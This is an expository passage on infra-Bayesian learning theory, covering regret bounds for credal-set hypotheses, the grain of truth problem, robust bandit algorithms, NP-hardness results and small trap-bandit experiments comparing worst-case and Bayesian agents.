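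Not every class of hypotheses is learnable. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of $1 per round forever, the other leads to nothing, and the agent can choose only once. Whichever door it picks, its average regret stays at $1 under the hypothesis that the reward is behind the other door. At the other extreme, an agent has no regret under the hypothesis that anything might happen, because that hypothesis guarantees no reward. Low regret therefore ensures a high reward only if the hypothesis guarantees that the agent can get one.

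A Bayesian agent that gives every environment in a countable learnable class a positive probability will learn the class just by following its optimal policy. The same is true when each hypothesis is a set of environments. The optimal policy is then the one with the highest average guaranteed value across the hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

To prove this, let wᵢ be the prior probability of hypothesis i, and let Rᵢ be a policy's worst-case average regret per round under that hypothesis. The best guaranteed values don't depend on the policy, so the optimal policy minimises the weighted total Σ wᵢRᵢ. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies brings every Rᵢ to 0, and therefore the weighted total too. The optimal policy's total is no larger, so it also goes to 0. None of the Rᵢ can be negative, so each is at most the total divided by wᵢ and must go to 0 as well.

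Because of the division by wᵢ, the limit on regret is looser for hypotheses with a low prior probability. If the weighted total is 0.0001 per round, the regret is at most 0.0002 for a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1/2, but it could be as high as 0.1 for one with a prior probability of 1/1,000.

### Why put probabilities on sets?

This theorem uses exact probabilities for the hypotheses and worst-case reasoning inside each one. In a 2025 online exchange, a reader asked Kosoy what justifies combining the two. The reader understood why an environment might contain probabilities and why an agent might have Knightian uncertainty about the environment, but found it strange to add another layer of probabilities.

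Kosoy first replied that learning theorists already use both prior-weighted regret and worst-case regret, and that the versions for sets are direct analogues. She also pointed out that nobody has to use the prior-weighted version, and that her own papers with Appel prove bounds that hold for every hypothesis in a class. A third option is to have Knightian uncertainty about the hypotheses too, by using a set of priors. This includes the other two as special cases. Finally, she replied that if an agent does have a prior and judges policies by their prior-weighted guarantees, then prior-weighted regret is exactly how far it falls short of an agent that knows the true hypothesis.

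The reader then asked how anyone could justify assigning probabilities to hypotheses when none of them is true. Kosoy answered that the hypotheses don't include an exact description of the world but probably do include a looser one that contains the truth. An agent could start with a prior that favours simple descriptions of the world but takes too much computation to use, then replace each description with a looser one that is easier to compute with. Alternatively, the probabilities could just express how much regret the agent tolerates under each hypothesis. Complex hypotheses take longer to learn, so it makes sense to give less weight to regret under them.

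The second answer seems better. Probabilities normally apply to claims that exclude each other, but whenever "high" is true, "low" is too. Weights of one half each therefore can't be the probabilities that the two hypotheses are true. They make sense as a statement of priorities, which doesn't need the kind of evidence that an exact degree of belief would.

### The grain of truth problem

Learning is especially hard when the environment contains other learners. Suppose Alice wins $1 from Bob whenever she correctly guesses which side of a coin he is about to show. She assumes he shows heads with some fixed probability, so she keeps count and guesses the side he has shown more often. Bob makes the same assumption about her guesses and shows whichever side she has guessed less often. Both assumptions are wrong, because each player's choices depend on the other's past choices.

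Alice could consider a larger class of strategies that includes Bob's counting rule. But she would then need a more complicated strategy to do well against all of them, and if Bob reasons the same way, his new strategy may lie outside her new class. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a general and natural class of strategies that contains a strategy for learning the whole class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the problem as still open, despite some progress with reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

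A partial hypothesis avoids the problem. Alice might consider the hypothesis that Bob shows heads with a probability of at least 0.7 in every round, whatever has happened before. This can be true even if Bob follows an elaborate learning algorithm that Alice could never describe, and it guarantees her 70 cents per round. Her class of hypotheses only has to contain a useful fact about Bob's strategy, not the strategy itself.

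The more common response is *agnostic learning*, which makes no assumption about the environment and guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak argue that this guarantee is often too hard to achieve. In bandit problems, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies in the class, and there are impossibility results for infinite classes.

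### Robust bandits

In a *bandit* problem, the agent chooses an action, called an *arm*, in every round and sees the result, like a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In a *robust bandit*, each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. After the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm. The agent then sees an outcome drawn from this distribution, and its reward depends on the arm and the outcome. The adversary can base its choice on the whole history, so the outcomes needn't follow any stable pattern.

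Choosing between the two urns is a robust bandit problem with two arms. When the number of arms is small, older algorithms designed for adversarial settings already give low regret, so the newer work concerns problems with infinitely many arms.

In Kosoy's example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day to keep waiting times short. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total for the beach and the cinema are both unknown constants. How that total divides between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and even the lights themselves, so the hypotheses leave the division open.

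In the worst case, all the residents take whichever of their two roads has the longer wait. Giving the two junctions different settings therefore can't improve the guarantee. The city only has to learn how to balance the residents' waiting time against that of drivers on the third road, and doesn't have to predict who will go to the beach.

Each hypothesis here is a linear equation that sets expected beach trips plus expected cinema trips equal to a constant. In work first posted in 2024, Kosoy proves a regret bound for a class of hypotheses of this kind. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret per round. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms.

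This is interesting only if the outcome contains more than the reward. If the agent saw only the reward, a linear equation would either determine the expected reward or not constrain it at all. Kosoy found that hypotheses that only limit the expected reward often lead to poor bounds.

The bound also depends on the angle at which the equations cut the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis confines the expected outcome to a horizontal line. A line at height 1 touches the disc at a single point, but at height 0.99 the allowed outcomes extend 0.14 to either side. An error of 0.01 in the hypothesis can therefore change the guaranteed reward by 14 times that amount. Kosoy's thesis shows that every bound of this type must depend on the angle.

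These bounds describe how regret grows and can be very loose for a particular problem. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. Five unknown numbers describe how two of the symptoms respond, and a third symptom is unpredictable. Her values for this example give a bound of about 4,600√T, even without the hidden constant and logarithmic factors. If each month's reward is between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until T is above 21 million months.

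Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the observations so far, selects the one with the highest guaranteed value, and plays the best arm for it. This choice of hypothesis is optimistic, although each hypothesis is valued by its worst case. If the arm yields at least the guaranteed value, the agent has no regret. If it keeps yielding less, the outcomes conflict with the selected hypothesis, and the algorithm discards that hypothesis.

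### Bounds for wider problems

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any problem in which the agent makes a decision, sees an observation and calculates a reward. A decision can be a whole policy for an episode with many steps, so the theory covers some reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, a household robot can describe its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions, partly because they react to what it did earlier.

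They measure a problem's difficulty by how much the agent could lose under hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its current estimate. A good decision should either earn close to the best guaranteed value or reveal which hypotheses are wrong. With sets, one hypothesis can be hard to distinguish from another without the reverse being true. If the true minimum is 60 red balls, everything that can happen is also compatible with a minimum of 30, but draws from an urn with 30 red balls would soon be evidence against a minimum of 60.

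The algorithm gets its estimates from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits in the long run if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore profit forever, so the odds can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis.

An extra bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7, an arm actually yields 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. A prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, so only the extra bettor can correct it.

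For linear robust bandits, the resulting bound grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, the regret bound over T episodes grows as H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The general upper and lower bounds don't match (in one case they are T^(3/4) and √T), but they are close enough to show which problems have sublinear power-law regret, provided the agent can estimate the hypotheses well enough. Appel and Kosoy don't address how long their algorithms take to run.

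### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper gives the first efficient learner for a class of robust bandits. The learner runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds, T, and the size of the problem's description, and its regret is about √T. No learner can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the limit.

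The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations link the arm x to the expected outcome y. The learner combines x and y into a vector (1, x, y). The true equations confine these vectors to a flat subspace, which the learner has to discover from noisy averages. It represents what it has found so far with an ellipsoid and treats an outcome as feasible for an arm if the combined vector lies inside the ellipsoid.

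A simple version works in blocks of n rounds:

1. If some arm has no feasible outcome yet, play it. Otherwise, play the arm whose worst feasible outcome has the highest reward.
2. After n rounds with the same arm, average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. If not, leave the ellipsoid alone.

In the traffic example, suppose that under one setting of the lights, the first block averages 0.3 for the beach and 0.5 for the cinema. The learner then treats only outcomes near this point as feasible. If a later block with the same setting averages 0.6 and 0.2, the feasible set becomes roughly the line segment between the two points, where the total is always 0.8. If residents never deviate from the first pattern, the learner never discovers the rest of the line, but it doesn't need to because it is getting the reward it expects.

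The ellipsoid starts too small, so the learner overlooks some bad outcomes and overrates its arms, which is the same optimism as in Kosoy's algorithm. A block that surprises the learner may add up to n to the regret, but it also makes the ellipsoid much larger, so the number of such blocks grows only logarithmically. Every other block adds about √n, because averaging n noisy outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√n per round. The total regret is about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the blocks have 10,000 rounds each and the regret is on the order of 10,000.

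The faster version allows every outcome in the ball but adds a penalty that grows with the outcome's distance from what the learner has seen. It recomputes the average after each round instead of waiting for the block to end, and it ends the block as soon as the penalty, multiplied by the number of rounds so far, reaches a fixed limit. A large surprise therefore ends a block after a few rounds, while a small one may take thousands. This reduces the regret over a million rounds to the order of 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement when they gave it their notes on the simpler version.

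Finding the best arm is difficult because it means maximising a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. This gives a quadratic problem with a small, fixed number of constraints, which an existing method can solve in polynomial time.

### Small changes that make learning hard

Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small changes to this learning problem make it NP-hard. An efficient learner for any of the changed problems would give an efficient algorithm, possibly a randomised one, for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

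| Change to the problem | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| The arms form a simplex instead of a ball | Still easy |
| The arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The arm can change how the outcome enters the equations | NP-hard |

The first three of these changes replace smooth balls with shapes that have corners. A simplex of arms causes no difficulty because it has few corners, which the learner can treat as a short list of arms. But a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

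The proof for the cube uses the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each corner of the cube represents one division. The equations force part of the outcome to record the differences between the two ends of every link. Since the outcome must stay inside a ball, larger differences leave less room for the remaining part, which determines the reward. The adversary makes that part as negative as the ball allows, so the arm with the best guarantee represents the division that cuts the most links.

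The network proof shows that finding the best arm is hard even if we know the hypothesis. Learning must be hard too, because an efficient learner would let us find that arm. We would act as the adversary, responding to each arm the learner plays with its worst allowed outcome, and then pick at random from the arms it played. If the learner's regret is low, that arm probably has nearly the best guarantee.

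The reverse isn't true. In another construction, each hypothesis is a hidden group of k nodes, and choosing the best arm means naming that group. The adversary's responses are compatible with every group of k mutually linked nodes in a network, so a learner with low regret would have to find such a group by itself, which is NP-hard.

The first row of the table seems the most troubling. When an agent can observe one of finitely many outcomes, the natural outcome set is the set of probability distributions over them, which is a simplex. The result doesn't rule out efficient learning with a few outcomes or for special families of hypotheses, but it means the new algorithm can't carry over directly to the most ordinary kind of credal set.

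### Experiments with small agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests its programs on two kinds of bandit problem and on Newcomb's problem, where they have nothing to learn.

In the first bandit, one arm pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities anew in each round. The infra-Bayesian program always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 40 cents per round. Each Bayesian program it competed with was certain of one pair of endpoints from these ranges. Only one pair, 0.7 and 0.4, favours the first arm. On average, pulling the second arm earns at most 30 cents per round less than pulling the first, while pulling the first can earn up to 50 cents less than pulling the second.

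This result is mainly about bad priors. A uniform prior over the allowed range gives the arms average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, so a Bayesian program using it would also have pulled the second arm. The robust program avoids having to choose a prior.

The program would also stay with the second arm if the first paid off far more often for a million rounds. The paper defends this as correct, since an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. But the program does so because it has only one hypothesis. If it also had the hypothesis that the first arm pays at least 60% of the time, a low-regret algorithm could benefit when the first arm paid well and still earn about 40 cents per round if that arm got worse.

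The second test, the *trap bandit*, does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the program isn't told which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program assigns probabilities to which arm is better but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian programs assign probabilities to both. "Greedy" programs choose the arm with the highest expected reward, while those using Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as though it were true.

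| Worlds that are risky | Program | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
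| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world, a stricter standard than the guaranteed value. The infra-Bayesian program tied with a greedy Bayesian program that had the right prior, and did far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian.

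The numbers fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Pulling that arm yields 9.6 less on average than pulling the other one, so in a typical risky world the infra-Bayesian program pulled it once. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4, so a loss of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The program apparently learned which arm gave the higher reward, then avoided it because it might be trapped.

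With the same figures, a greedy Bayesian program that knows which arm is better will avoid that arm whenever it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. A program that gave safe and risky worlds equal probabilities would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The large difference in the table comes from a program that was 99% sure the world was safe when 99% of worlds were risky. The comparison shows that worst-case reasoning can protect an agent from an overconfident prior, but not that it outperforms a prior chosen with ordinary caution.

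Neither bandit tests the regret theorems. According to the paper, its agents' regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. To have low regret under "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses, a program would have to keep trying the better arm until it could tell whether there was a trap. One catastrophe loses as much reward as pulling the worse arm 2,500 times in a safe world, so testing for the trap can't be worthwhile within 100 pulls, though it could be over a million.
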